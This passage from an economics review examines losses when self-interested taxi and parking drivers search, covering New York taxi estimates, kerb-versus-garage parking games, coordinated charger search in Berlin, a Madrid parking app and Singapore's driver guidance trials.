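where λ is the number of people looking for a taxi and α measures how hard it is for them and the taxis to find each other. Solving for λ gives the demand. If 100 empty taxis make 50 pickups and α is 1, about 69 people were looking and 19 went without. The variation in pickups from day to day identifies α, and a rise in fares in September 2012 showed how many passengers a higher price drives away.

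By this estimate, about 53,000 of some 250,000 would-be passengers failed to find a taxi in each day shift, although about 5,800 taxis were empty at any moment. Three quarters of these passengers were in a neighbourhood that had a taxi for them, but the two did not meet. The other quarter were in places with too few taxis. For example, Greenwich Village could have too few taxis while Midtown had too many.

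Buchholz then replaced each driver's own profit with the combined gain to drivers and passengers from one more taxi in a location, leaving fares and the difficulty of matching taxis with passengers unchanged. In the new equilibrium, drivers' profits rise by about 17%, from $3.27 million to $3.84 million per shift. That would make the ratio of optimum to equilibrium at least 1.17 for drivers' profits, because a planner who cared only about drivers might raise them further. The loss is much larger than the 2% in the 40-taxi example, but the ratio is still far from the worst case of 2.

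The effects of moving one taxi can help explain such a loss. In Buchholz's model, moving an empty taxi from Brooklyn to Midtown at 9 a.m. adds 1.3 trips over the rest of the shift and about $48 of surplus. Moving one from Lower Manhattan to Kennedy airport reduces trips by 4.8 and surplus by $53. The effects last two or three hours, because each passenger takes the taxi somewhere else, where it changes other drivers' chances of finding a passenger.

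The estimate depends on the assumption that drivers are already at an equilibrium, so it can't reveal their mistakes. If drivers were making many mistakes, Buchholz would have put the empty taxis in the wrong places and inferred the wrong demand. The New York street tests give the equilibrium assumption some support. The 23.5% figure for perfect meeting also needs a small correction, since Buchholz's dollar totals for it imply 21.4%. With either figure, a technology that helps nearby taxis and passengers find each other is worth at least as much in this model as drivers who search for the common good. The gains in the two rows can't be added, because some passengers would get a taxi under either change.

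Fréchette and colleagues' model determines how many taxis work at each hour, but not which neighbourhoods they choose. Their dispatcher matches each passenger with the closest empty taxi within a mile, and taxis without a match drive around at random. The gain from dispatch therefore comes from better information about who is nearby, and the drivers remain as self-interested as before.

Much of it also comes from drivers starting more shifts and staying out longer, because taxis spend 8.65% less time searching between passengers and earn more. The number of active taxis grows by 9.6% with no new licences, while trips per active taxi rise by only about 2.4%. Passengers' average wait falls by just 1.94%.

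In very dense conditions, passengers even wait longer with a dispatcher than when hailing a taxi in the street, because the dispatcher commits a taxi some way off when another may be about to drop someone nearby. Zhang and Ghanem also mention earlier work of theirs in which taxis outperformed ride-hailing apps in high-demand locations. The benefit of dispatching depends on everyone joining. When Fréchette and colleagues gave the dispatcher half of the taxis and half of the potential passengers, total trips fell by about 22%, because taxis and passengers in each half were further apart.

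### Losses that drivers don't cause

Brancaccio and colleagues studied when a market with decentralised search is efficient. They took the difficulty of meeting as given, as Buchholz did in the first row, and showed that it causes two distortions. Carriers and customers who start searching ignore how they change everyone else's chance of a match. Customers also choose destinations without considering where the trip will leave the carrier.

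The second distortion matters for taxis because it comes from passengers and fares. Someone who rides to a distant suburb pays for the distance, but not for the time the driver then spends looking for another passenger. Efficiency requires that a carrier gain equally from every customer it might meet, and distance-based fares don't achieve this. Even a fleet of perfectly cooperative drivers would lose something if it had to accept every passenger at such fares.

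Shipping gave Brancaccio and colleagues a good test of whether the need to search prevents some matches. If ships and cargoes met without difficulty, an extra ship would not change the number of matches in a region that already had more ships than cargoes. They used bad weather at sea, which changes the number of ships that arrive for reasons unrelated to trade, and found that the number of matches changed even in those regions. Their percentages don't carry over to taxis, because shipowners negotiate their prices and taxi drivers don't.

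The published version of *Search Frictions and Efficiency in Decentralized Transport Markets* (2023) adds that a central platform matching all ships and cargoes would do no better than the best taxes and subsidies. The platform would remove the search problem, but it would also use its market power to raise its own profit.

### Drivers with apps

New York's records end in 2013, before apps matched most passengers with drivers. In *What Drives the Efficiency in Ridesharing Markets?*, Al-Chanati and Iyer (2021) found that app drivers in Austin headed for areas where the platform had raised fares and had much less trouble finding passengers than New York's taxi drivers. Both findings are what one would expect of rational drivers with better information.

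Drivers still aren't interchangeable. *Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium* lists three factors that fully explained the difference in earnings between men and women in a study by Cook, Diamond and colleagues of 1.87 million Uber drivers in the United States. Driving speed accounted for half of the difference, experience on the platform for a third, and the choice of where and when to work for the rest. So experience matters for app drivers too, and drivers' preferences about places keep them from all searching alike. How drivers search can matter as much as where they search. *Slower searching yields higher efficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that taxi drivers who search slowly have an advantage, which a model that only allocates time among streets would miss.

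Better information doesn't necessarily bring app drivers close to the optimum. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Interventions of Strategic Driver Relocation for Ride-Hailing Platforms*, start from the idea that idle drivers with enough information could correct imbalances between supply and demand by themselves, but describe the extent of this as unclear. According to *Assessing On-Demand Mobility Services and Policy Impacts* (2025), the number of cruising taxis in Shanghai fell from over 49,000 in 2015 to around 30,900 in 2024, mainly because of ride-hailing, but studies of ride-hailing have found that its drivers also cover too many miles without a passenger.

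## Does the same gap appear when drivers cruise for parking?

Private motorists looking for parking crowd one another much as taxi drivers do, and models of parking have the same gap between the system optimum and what self-interested drivers achieve. A failed search is worse for a motorist than for a taxi driver, who can pick up the next passenger. The motorist has used up time and fuel and still has to pay for a garage. Competition for cheap kerb places can go on until drivers as a group gain nothing from them.

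### Eighty drivers for twenty places

*Leveraging information in vehicular parking games* (Kokolaki, Karaliopoulos and Stavrakakis, 2012) models drivers who reach a city centre at about the same time. Each can go straight to a garage, which has room for everyone, or try for one of a few cheap kerbside places. Those who don't get one end up in the garage.

Suppose there are 100 drivers and 20 kerb places. Parking costs 1 at the kerb, 4 in the garage, and 5 for a driver who goes to the garage after failing at the kerb. The extra 1 is the value of the wasted time and fuel. If k drivers compete for the kerb, and k is at least 20, each succeeds with chance 20/k and can expect to pay

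(20/k) × 1 + (1 − 20/k) × 5 = 5 − 80/k.

This is less than the garage's 4 as long as fewer than 80 drivers compete, so more drivers keep choosing the kerb until 80 are trying for the 20 places. An eighty-first driver would then do better in the garage, and none of the 80 can gain by leaving, so the drivers are at a Nash equilibrium.

| Drivers competing for the kerb | Expected cost for each of them | Total cost for all 100 drivers |
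|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 340 |
| 40 | 3 | 360 |
| 60 | 3.67 | 380 |
| 80 | 4 | 400 |
| 100 | 4.20 | 420 |

The total cost is lowest, at 340, when exactly 20 drivers go to the kerb and 80 to the garage. At the equilibrium it is 400, the same as if there were no kerb places. The 20 drivers who get a kerb place save 3 each, but the 60 who try and fail lose 1 each, so competition for the cheaper parking cancels its whole benefit.

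As with taxis, drivers consider the average result and ignore the marginal one. Once 20 drivers are competing, another one adds 1 to the total cost without increasing the number of cars that park at the kerb. In taxi models, the loss is usually at most half because an extra taxi never reduces the total number of pickups. That limit doesn't apply to parking, where an extra driver reduces the total saving.

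The loss looks larger or smaller depending on the measure. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 400/340, or about 1.18. Compared with using the garage, the optimum saves 60 and the equilibrium saves nothing, so the ratio of savings is infinite. The cost ratio also varies with the number of drivers. It peaks at 1.23 with 80 drivers and falls to 1.03 with 500, although the waste is 60 in both cases.

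Making a failed search more unpleasant doesn't help much. If failing at the kerb cost 6 instead of 5, only 50 drivers would compete, but the 30 losers would waste 2 each, for the same total of 60. In general, with R kerb places at cost 1, a garage at cost β and a cost of γ for those who fail first, the number of competing drivers is

R(γ − 1)/(γ − β),

unless there are fewer drivers than that, in which case they all compete. Waste falls only when failing is so cheap that everyone tries the kerb. If it cost 4.5, all 100 drivers would compete, and the 80 losers would waste 40 in total. For this reason Kokolaki and colleagues suggest putting garages close to the kerb places, so that drivers who fail lose little time. A smaller difference between the two prices also reduces the waste, because there is less to compete for.

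### Time as the price of a free place

In the game, drivers decide once and chance determines who parks. On a real street, drivers spend time and fuel circling and can choose how long to keep looking. *Cruising for parking* (Shoup, 2006) models this choice for a driver who finds all the free kerb parking taken but space in an expensive garage. Drivers are more likely to cruise if kerb parking is cheap, the garage is expensive, fuel is cheap, the stay is long, they are alone in the car, and they place a low value on their time.

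Simple arithmetic explains most of the list. A driver who parks for two hours saves $8 at the kerb if the garage charges $4 an hour more. Ignoring fuel, cruising is worthwhile for a driver whose time is worth $20 an hour if it takes less than 24 minutes. That limit falls to 12 minutes if the driver parks for only one hour, or if there is a passenger whose time is also worth $20 an hour.

Real drivers also differ in traits such as patience and length of stay, whereas all 100 drivers in the game are alike. A patient driver who plans to stay all afternoon can still gain from cruising when the average cruiser only breaks even. Competition eliminates the whole benefit only when everyone's alternatives are equally good.

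Arnott and Inci (2005), in *An Integrated Model of Downtown Parking and Traffic Congestion*, reached a similar result without a garage. In their model, all parking is at the kerb and every place is full, so a cruising car takes each place as soon as it comes free. The number of visits an hour therefore depends only on the number of places and the length of a stay. The number of cars cruising rises or falls until the full cost of a trip limits demand to that number of visits.

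Suppose a district has 100 parking places and each visit lasts an hour, so it can receive 100 visitors an hour, and that 100 people an hour would come if a trip cost them $12 in time and money. If driving there takes $4 worth of time and parking is free, the search must take $8 worth of time, because a shorter search would attract more than 100 visitors an hour. A $5 parking fee would reduce the search to $3 worth of time, and an $8 fee would eliminate it. The trip costs each visitor $12 in every case, but with the $8 fee the city collects $800 an hour in place of the time visitors would have spent searching.

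Arnott and Inci therefore call cruising "pure deadweight loss", meaning a cost to drivers that nobody else receives as income. The example fixes the driving time, but in their model cruising cars also slow the traffic, so eliminating them speeds up everyone else, and the gain is at least as large as the cruising cost. Raising the fee reduces cruising time, with one exception. If the streets are so jammed that fewer cars get through than in lighter traffic, a moderate rise in the fee can increase the number of cars cruising, even though it reduces the total number on the street.

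It is hard to say how large this waste is in a real city. Arnott and Inci cite Shoup's summary of 13 studies, in which on average 30% of traffic was cruising and a search took 7.8 minutes. They warn that almost all of these studies were one-off, and probably covered places where people already thought cruising was a problem. Hampshire and Shoup (2019) also caution against applying an average to a whole city. In central Zurich, for example, the share of cars that were cruising between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. varied from 20% to 70%.

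### Taking the nearest place

Even when there are enough places for everyone, drivers can take the wrong ones. *Parking Slot Assignment Games* (Ayala, Wolfson and colleagues, 2011) considers cars scattered over a district that know where all the free places and the other cars are. Each driver wants to minimise their own driving distance. If several cars head for the same place, the closest gets it and the others incur a large penalty.

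Their small example has two cars and two places:

| | Distance to place 1 | Distance to place 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Car 2 | 50 | 80 |

Car 1 is closer than car 2 to both parking places, and its driver prefers place 1, the nearer one. Car 2 then has to go to place 2, and the two drive 90 in total. If car 1 went to place 2 instead, car 2 could take place 1 and the total would be 70. By choosing place 1, the driver of car 1 saves 10 but adds 30 to the other driver's trip.

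Ayala and colleagues find the equilibrium for any number of cars by pairing the car and the free place that are closest together, removing both, and repeating. No driver can gain by choosing a different place, because every nearer one has already gone to a car closer to it.

This procedure also solves a version of the stable marriage problem, which is to pair two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their own partners. Here, drivers rank places by distance, and each place is assigned a ranking of the cars from nearest to farthest. In a stable pairing, no driver can take a closer place from whoever has it, but the total distance may still be much longer than necessary.

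Ayala and colleagues proved that the ratio of equilibrium distance to optimal distance has no upper limit. Their proof uses n cars and n places, with car i at a distance of j × nⁱ from place j. In equilibrium, the car closest to all the places takes the nearest one, and the car farthest from them takes the farthest one. With ten cars, the equilibrium distance is about nine times what it would be if this order were reversed.

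These distances are odd because two places that are close together for one driver are very far apart for another. With three or more cars, that can't happen on two-way streets. But an ordinary straight street leads to the same conclusion. Suppose car A is at one end, a free place is one block along, car B is just under one block past that place, and a second free place is one block beyond B. B is slightly closer to the first place than A is and takes it, so A has to drive almost three blocks to the second. Together they drive about four blocks instead of two, although B saves only a few metres.

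If we repeat this pattern further down the street, after a gap of just under three blocks, four cars drive about 14 blocks in total instead of 4. Each time we double the pattern in the same way, with a gap slightly shorter than the existing pattern, the ratio of the two distances grows by more than 50%, so it has no upper limit.

Such an unlucky arrangement of cars and places is rare. *Pricing of Parking for Congestion Reduction* (Ayala, Wolfson and colleagues, 2012) reports simulations in which the average distance at equilibrium was at most 1.3 times the optimum, so the optimum would save up to 23% of the driving. The researchers point out that no authority can tell drivers where to park, so they consider prices the city could set instead.

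### When knowing less, or thinking less, helps

These games assume that drivers have complete information and calculate an equilibrium from it, which is a demanding assumption for someone looking for a parking place. In the kerb and garage game, drivers who know less can pay less. Kokolaki and colleagues considered drivers who know the maximum number of others who might be searching but have no idea how many actually are, and assumed that each driver prepares for the worst case.

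In the example with 20 places, suppose drivers know only that up to 100 cars might be looking. Each then acts as if all 100 were there and tries for the kerb with a probability of 80%, as in the equilibrium for 100 drivers who randomise. If there are only 25 drivers, about 20 of them try for the kerb, which is the ideal number. Because the number varies by chance, they pay about 43 in total on average, compared with an optimum of 40. If they had known there were only 25 of them, they would all have tried for the kerb and paid 45.

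Ignorance helps only because it makes the drivers more cautious than the situation requires, and they can be too cautious. If only ten drivers arrived, about two would pay for the garage while kerb places stood empty, and the total would be about 16 instead of 10.

Information has a similar double effect in *To Observe or Not to Observe* (Ratliff, Dowling and colleagues, 2016), which treats a group of blocks as a queue. Drivers who can see how many others are circling join the queue if they expect a place to be worth the wait. They ignore the delay they cause later drivers, so they join queues longer than the system optimum allows. When drivers have to pay for information about the queue, the equilibrium can be very far from the optimum, especially in busy districts, but there can still be an overall gain when some drivers stay uninformed.

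Karaliopoulos, Katsikopoulos and Lambrinos, in *Bounded rationality can make parking search more efficient*, replaced the calculating drivers with ones who follow a simple rule. "Bounded rationality" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for making good decisions with limited time, knowledge and computing power. The rule has three steps:

1. Compare the lowest cost of each option. If the difference is a large enough share of the worst possible cost, go to the kerb.
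2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the lowest cost. If the kerb's chance is much worse, go to the garage.
3. If there is still no clear answer, compare the highest costs, which also leads to the garage.

Drivers differ in how large a difference they need in step 1. In the example, the lowest costs are 1 and 4 and the worst is 5, so the difference is 60% of the worst cost. Karaliopoulos and his co-authors use a hump-shaped spread of thresholds, in which most drivers are neither very sensitive nor very insensitive to price. If the thresholds run from 0 to 100%, about 65 of the 100 drivers go to the kerb and the total cost is about 385, compared with 400 at the equilibrium and 340 at the optimum.

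The simple rule does better because fewer drivers compete for the kerb. Each of the 65 who do has an expected cost of about 3.77, so a driver in the garage could save by joining them. The garage drivers stay where they are because they never make that calculation. If they were rational and switched until no one could gain by switching, the total would be back at 400.

This advantage depends on the number of drivers, because the rule sends a fixed share to the kerb however many are looking. With these numbers, the rule is cheaper than the equilibrium for between 28 and about 123 drivers. With 25 drivers, it leaves about four kerb places empty. With 200, it sends about 130 to compete for 20 places and costs more than sending everyone straight to the garage. In an example by Karaliopoulos and colleagues with 25 kerb places, the rule was also more expensive with more than 110 drivers.

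It is uncertain whether real drivers behave like this. The authors surveyed about 1,120 drivers in Nicosia, Cyprus, in June 2012. About 5% always parked in the street, 14% always used a car park, and the rest used both. Among those who always used car parks, about 15% chose by price alone and 37% by distance alone. These answers are consistent with drivers considering one factor at a time, but the authors did not observe anyone's choices. Around 800 respondents had just parked in one particular car park, so the sample probably under-represents people who prefer to park in the street.

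Even so, motorists looking for parking are more likely than taxi drivers to follow simple rules. A taxi driver searches many times in a shift, and new drivers in New York seem to have taken about a year to search like experienced ones. Motorists usually search for only one space per trip, and in an unfamiliar district they may never use what they learn. Commuters are the main exception, because they search the same streets every morning.

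### Searching for a charger in Berlin

Coordination could in principle recover the loss, and researchers have simulated it on real street maps. Guillet and Schiffer (2022), in *Coordinated Charging Station Search in Stochastic Environments*, studied electric-car drivers looking for an available public charger in Berlin. Maps of available chargers are unreliable, partly because ordinary cars block some chargers, so a driver may have to visit several. Two drivers with similar directions may also arrive at the same one.

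Guillet and Schiffer simulated 2 to 10 drivers who started within a few hundred metres of one another and each had five minutes to find a charger. The drivers departed either at the same moment or over a period of up to 15 minutes. Chargers were free 25% of the time in one set of simulations and 60% in the other. The system cost combined the drivers' search times with heavy penalties for drivers who found no charger.

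In the baseline, a navigation service gave each driver the route that would be best for that driver if no one else were searching. The cost was 15% lower than when drivers searched without help. The next table shows how much further it fell when drivers shared information or a central planner directed them.

| Form of coordination | Fall in system cost compared with individual routes |
|---|---|
| Drivers share which chargers they have found occupied, before setting out | 13% |
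| Drivers share this throughout the search | 18% |
| Drivers share which chargers they plan to visit | 26% |
| A central planner directs each driver to the next charger | 28% |

Sharing plans worked almost as well as central control, but only because the drivers used the information cooperatively. When Guillet and Schiffer simulated drivers who used other people's plans for their own benefit, those who set out last could see where the earlier ones were heading and get to the same chargers first. Cooperation avoided these conflicts and lowered the overall cost when drivers set out within about a minute of one another, but made little difference when departures were further apart. With five drivers starting together, it also cut the difference in average cost between the best-placed and the worst-placed driver by 56% when chargers were scarce and by 60% when they were plentiful.

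Most of the 26% and 28% reductions came from drivers finding a charger when they would otherwise have found none. A driver's chance of finding one rose by nine percentage points on average in both cases, and by about 30 points with ten drivers and a wide search area. Search times fell by 9% on average when drivers shared plans and by only 3% under the central planner.

The drivers who would have done worst gained the most. Where chargers were scarce, the longest individual search time fell by 30% with shared plans and by 35% with a central planner, while the shortest hardly changed. The lowest individual success rate rose from 2% to as much as 32%.

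Drivers who set out early could lose from coordination. When departures were spread over 15 minutes, the first driver normally had a good choice of chargers before any rivals appeared, so coordination had little to offer them. A plan that is good for the group may send that driver farther away and leave the nearby chargers for later drivers, as happens to car 1 in the two-car example. Later drivers gain more than the early driver loses, but the early driver would do better by ignoring the plan. A regular user will be early on some days and late on others, and could come out ahead over a few months, but someone who always sets out first would not.

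### Guided and unguided drivers in Madrid

The Berlin simulations left out drivers who don't use the service. *Reducing Street Parking Search Time via Smart Assignment Strategies* (Hemmatpour, Dogani and Laoutaris, 2025) included them in a simulation of central Madrid, with 12,365 street places and real traffic counts from April 2024. About one driver in six used a parking app. The others could see free places only within about a block.

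The researchers tried four versions of the app. The simplest showed every user the nearest free place, so several users could choose the same one. The second gave each user a different place, chosen to minimise the users' total travel time. The third also used past records to avoid places that someone else was likely to take first. The fourth used the position of every unguided driver, which no real service could know, and served as an upper limit. Drivers who found nothing within 30 minutes gave up. The table gives the results for 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., and its search times include only successful searches.

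| App | Guided drivers who parked | Unguided drivers who parked | Guided search time | Unguided search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 34% | 39% | 19.2 min | 17.8 min |
| Coordinated | 70% | 31% | 9.9 min | 19.8 min |
| Coordinated, with forecasts | 78% | 29% | 6.7 min | 20.0 min |
| Coordinated, with full knowledge | 85% | 28% | 8.8 min | 19.9 min |

When the app gave only information, its users did worse than people without it. It sent many of them to the same place, and most arrived too late. These users were not rational in the models' sense, because they ignored the other cars heading there. In the equilibrium that Ayala and colleagues computed, a driver avoids a place if someone else is closer. The gain from coordination in Madrid therefore comes partly from correcting the users' mistake, so it can't be used to estimate the loss from self-interest.

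Coordination then more than doubled the users' success rate, mostly by lowering everyone else's. Weighted by group size, about 38% of all drivers parked successfully with the information-only app and 36 or 37% with the coordinated versions. The number of places was fixed and too small to meet demand, so a place the app found for a user was usually one an unguided driver would have taken. The app's advantage was greatest when between 20 and 25% of places were free. With more free places, unguided drivers also did well, and with almost none, there were few to share out.

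Hemmatpour and colleagues emphasise that guided drivers searched for 67% less time than unguided ones. But both groups were in the same simulation, and one was making the other's search longer. The simulation also leaves out the traffic delays that cruising causes, and it assumes that about a tenth of traffic is looking for parking, a share that varied widely within one afternoon in Zurich.

The app's users cooperate with one another and compete with the city's other drivers, like the taxi companies in Zhang and Ghanem's theory. A taxi company that employed every driver would collect all the fares and could pay the drivers it sent to quiet zones. Motorists looking for parking have no common employer and no fares to pool. The app's operator earns its income from users, so it has no reason to leave parking spaces for non-users.

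## Will drivers follow a central plan, and does it pay when they do?

The parking app in Madrid helped its users mostly at the expense of drivers without it. A guidance system for taxis could do the same, and a plan for a whole fleet is useful only if enough drivers follow it. Cheng, Jha and Rajendram (2018), in *Taxis strike back*, reported five months of trials with working drivers in Singapore. The drivers used the Driver Guidance System, a phone app that suggests where an empty taxi should go next. When they followed the app, they found a passenger after 7.33 minutes on average, compared with 9.34 minutes on their other trips.

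### One plan for every taxi

The app's advice comes from a central computer that receives the position and status of nearly every taxi in Singapore and first uses this data to forecast demand. Jha, Cheng and colleagues found in *Upping the Game of Taxi Driving in the Age of Uber* that on most streets the chance of finding a passenger rises with the time since the last empty taxi passed. The computer therefore updates a street's forecast each time an empty taxi passes.

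An optimiser then divides the island into one-kilometre squares and works out how many empty taxis should move from each square to every other. It plans 30 minutes ahead and chooses the moves that maximise all drivers' total fares minus the cost of driving empty. Since demand is uncertain, it averages over several random draws from the forecast. It assumes that drivers without the app will cruise as they have in the past, and allows for the passengers they will pick up. The calculation runs again every minute.

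Drivers see one highlighted square on a map and, once they reach it, the most promising streets and taxi stands. They can ignore this guidance. Its aim is close to that of Agussurja and Lau's cooperative policy, which maximised the fleet's total occupied time, but only over the next two minutes.

In *Shortening the waiting time for your cab with a driver guidance system* (Channel News Asia, 2019), Cheng explained why the guidance app doesn't just show every driver a map of demand. Suppose 4,000 drivers learn that one region has 1,500 passengers and another has 500. If they all go to the first region, 37.5% of them find a passenger and the 500 people in the second get no taxi. If 3,000 go to the first and 1,000 to the second, every passenger gets a taxi and each driver has a 50% chance of a fare.

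No driver makes a sacrifice in this example, because anyone who switched regions would have a slightly worse chance. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium as well as the optimum, and the drivers only need someone to coordinate them. The real optimiser, however, maximises total revenue, which doesn't guarantee equal chances. It may send some drivers to places where they can expect to earn less than their colleagues.

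### Paying drivers to comply

Cheng and colleagues recruited 361 drivers in three batches, 304 of them in November 2017, and analysed trips up to the end of January 2018. Each batch's trial lasted a month. A driver earned 100 Singapore dollars for using the app for at least four hours in that month, and another 50 to 100 dollars for following its advice for at least an hour a day on average.

The researchers counted a driver as following advice in any minute when they were inside the suggested square or getting closer to it. They called a trip compliant if such minutes made up at least 60% of the search, even if the driver was going to that square anyway. They left out airport trips because of the long queues.

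| Time of day | Search before other trips | Search before compliant trips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. to 10 a.m. | 8.32 min | 7.53 min | 9% |
| 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 7.72 min | 6.34 min | 18% |
| 5 p.m. to midnight | 9.23 min | 7.89 min | 15% |
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 15.61 min | 10.67 min | 32% |
| All day | 9.34 min | 7.33 min | 22% |

The advantage was largest at night, when passengers are few and hard to predict. Part of the all-day difference comes from when drivers chose to comply. An unusually large share of compliant trips took place between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m., when searches are short anyway. If compliant trips had been spread over the day like the others, the difference would have been about 18%.

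Few trips were compliant, even with the payments. Of about 558,000 trips, 7,158 (1.3%) met the rule. The total averages more than 1,500 trips per driver, far too many for one month, so it must include trips outside the paid month, and 1.3% understates compliance during that month. But even if each driver made only 600 trips that month and all the compliant trips fell within it, the share would be about 3%. Just 44 drivers made 6,758 of the compliant trips.

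Those 44 drivers help rule out the explanation that only skilled drivers followed the advice. They took 7.34 minutes to find a passenger when they complied and 9.59 minutes when they did not. But they chose when to comply, and the advice was not randomly assigned to trips.

### Long searches and low compliance

The 60% rule has a more serious problem, because the length of a search affects whether it counts as compliant. If a driver sets off towards the suggested square and meets a passenger after two minutes, the search is 100% compliant. Another driver spends ten minutes in the square without success, then finds a passenger elsewhere 15 minutes later. That search is only 40% compliant, so it counts as non-compliant, although the driver tried the advice and it failed.

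The researchers' own figures suggest that this happened often. They fitted a straight line to 11,800 searches in which the driver complied for at least 10% of the time:

search time in minutes = 24.73 − 19.03 × share of the search spent complying.

They interpreted the slope as a saving of almost two minutes for every extra 10% of compliance. On the same line, however, a driver who complies for a tenth of a search takes about 23 minutes to find a passenger, while non-compliant trips average 9.34 minutes. Following the advice briefly can hardly more than double the search time. Much more likely, long searches gave drivers time to start or stop complying.

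If all 11,800 searches counted as guided, their average would probably be longer than 9.34 minutes. The line reaches 9.34 minutes at a compliance share of 81%, and the average share was almost certainly lower, since some 4,600 searches were below 60%. This comparison is also biased, this time against the app, because a long search is more likely to overlap with the advice by accident. The advice may well have helped, but the trial can't show by how much. Its 22% is close to the 20% that Agussurja and Lau predicted for self-interested drivers only by coincidence, since their figure compared whole fleets.

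Later results have the same problem to the extent that they compare compliant trips with others. Channel News Asia reported a saving of almost 27% after more than a year, with nearly 500 drivers, while the project's own page, *Driver Guidance System (DGS) for Taxi Drivers*, gives 34%. That page also describes a test in Tokyo in April 2020, in which 29 drivers hired for the purpose spent 12% less time vacant than ordinary drivers. Because this test compared drivers, it avoids the problem of sorting trips by compliance. But it was small and took place during a pandemic lockdown, and the two groups may have differed in skill.

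The evidence about information alone is stronger. In 2009, Singapore's airport installed boards showing drivers the length of the taxi queues and the arrival times of flights. Agarwal, Cheng and colleagues used this as a natural experiment and estimated that the boards cut drivers' waiting time by about 11%. The boards gave every driver the same facts and no instructions, so the gain came from drivers pursuing their own interests with better information.

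### From 5% to 100% of the fleet

Even a perfect trial with 361 drivers, in about 1.5% of Singapore's 24,000 taxis, would measure only the benefit to guided drivers. If a guided driver reaches a passenger whom another taxi would have found two minutes later, that driver gains a fare but the fleet gains nothing. The trial did not measure what happened to the other drivers.

Jha and colleagues simulated wider adoption, using all 24,000 taxis and the demand of a typical Wednesday. With 5% of the taxis guided, a guided taxi made 28 trips a day and an unguided one made 17. Guided taxis averaged fewer trips as more drivers used the system, because they competed more with one another. When every taxi was guided, each still made more trips than unguided taxis had at any level of adoption.

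That last result suggests that the plan adds trips for the whole fleet, since at full adoption there are no unguided drivers left to take passengers from. In the simulation, though, every guided driver obeyed. Whether full adoption would last depends on whether a driver could earn more by ignoring the app while everyone else followed it, which the simulation didn't test. With the 40 taxis in two zones, a driver who abandoned the fleet's best plan immediately gained 0.77 trips an hour.

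The unguided drivers also lacked the system's information. A fair test of cooperation would compare obedient drivers with self-interested ones who could see the same forecasts, as Agussurja and Lau did. Jha and colleagues compared obedient drivers with drivers who followed their old habits, so the gain they found combines the effects of better information, coordination and obedience.

### What drivers say they would accept

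Most studies of moving empty vehicles treat the moves as commands that the fleet carries out, according to *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (2024). For *i-Rebalance* (2024), Chen, Sun and colleagues instead interviewed 99 drivers. They ordered rides on Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing platform, and asked drivers to park for the interview when they arrived.

Each driver looked at maps of the city divided into squares, imagined being in the centre square with an empty car, and ranked it and its eight neighbours as places to go next. The researchers then suggested one of the nine, gave an expected income between 6 and 16 yuan, and asked whether the driver would go. Each driver answered 30 such questions.

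Drivers accepted more often when the income was higher and when they liked the square. Each place down a driver's own ranking reduced acceptance as much as a fall of about 1.5 yuan in expected income. A driver would therefore need about 12 yuan more to go to their ninth choice as willingly as to their first, which is more than the whole range of incomes on offer. Drivers who said they usually followed the platform's instructions also accepted more often.

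These choices were hypothetical. The drivers lost nothing by agreeing and never found out whether the promised income was real, so they may be more reluctant to comply on the road. The low compliance in the Singapore trial suggests this too, although its published figures don't separate trips made with the app switched off from trips on which the driver ignored the advice.

Chen and colleagues then built the drivers' answers into a simulation of 500 taxis in Chengdu. Drivers accepted 84% of the suggestions from a learning program that took account of each driver's preferences, and their total income was 10.0% higher than when they cruised by habit. When the researchers removed preferences from the part of the program that picks the square, acceptance fell to 68%, but income was still 9.4% higher than when drivers cruised by habit.

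The quality of the advice mattered more. Sending drivers to a random neighbouring square raised their income by 3.0%, while sending them to the neighbouring square with the most unmet demand raised it by only 1.8%, because too many went to the same places.

### Crowding wears down trust

Drivers who follow advice and fail to find a passenger may stop following it. Brar, Su and colleagues (2026) modelled this as a feedback loop in *Mean-Field Control of Adherence in Participation-Coupled Vehicle Rebalancing Systems*. A driver's trust is the success rate they have come to expect from taking part in the search. They follow the platform with a probability equal to that trust and otherwise act from habit. When the platform calls out more drivers, the search becomes more crowded, so drivers fail more often and lose trust.

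Their numerical example has 100 drivers and an average of 50 passengers in each round. Drivers acting from habit take part 30% of the time. The long-run results, worked out from their formulas, are:

| Chance that the platform calls on a given driver | Drivers' long-run trust | Trips in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | nearly 100% | 30 |
| 56% | 90% | 48 |
| 100% | 66% | 50 |

Calling on everyone all the time gains only two more trips than calling on 56%, but it reduces trust from 90% to 66%. Brar and colleagues proved that a platform using one constant level of recommendation can't in general maximise both trips and trust. They suggest choosing the strongest recommendation that keeps trust above a set minimum.

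Unlike a real city, the model has only one place to search, and the researchers did not fit it to real drivers. But it gives a reason why compliance measured in a small trial may not last as more drivers join. Guiding 361 taxis causes hardly any crowding, while a system with thousands of users can crowd the places it recommends.

### Two plans for Manhattan

Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, found a case in which a fleet did better when drivers disobeyed. They simulated 500 ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan over one day, from 4 a.m. to midnight, with 52,461 requests sampled from taxi records. The platform kept 30% of each fare and paid drivers who accepted its offers to move to another zone.

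They compared two ways of deciding on these offers. The reactive plan counts the requests that each zone has lost in the last ten minutes and sends one idle driver for each, with as little driving as possible. The anticipatory plan uses requests from the same time on earlier days to forecast requests for the next 30 minutes. It then chooses the moves that maximise the platform's expected profit, which is its commission on fares minus what it pays drivers to move.

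In the benchmark, every driver was obedient, meaning they accepted every passenger and every offer and never moved to another zone without an offer.

| All 500 drivers obedient | Reactive plan | Anticipatory plan |
|---|---|---|
| Requests served | 57.8% | 51.2% |
| Platform's profit for the day | $136,500 | $136,600 |
| Average driver's net income | $592 | $520 |
| Offers accepted | 2,508 | 1,016 |
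| Total paid for these moves | $15,600 | $3,270 |

The reactive and anticipatory plans earned the platform the same profit, but the anticipatory plan was worse for drivers and passengers and spread income unevenly among drivers. A driver at the 10th percentile of income earned $284 under the anticipatory plan, compared with $513 under the reactive plan.

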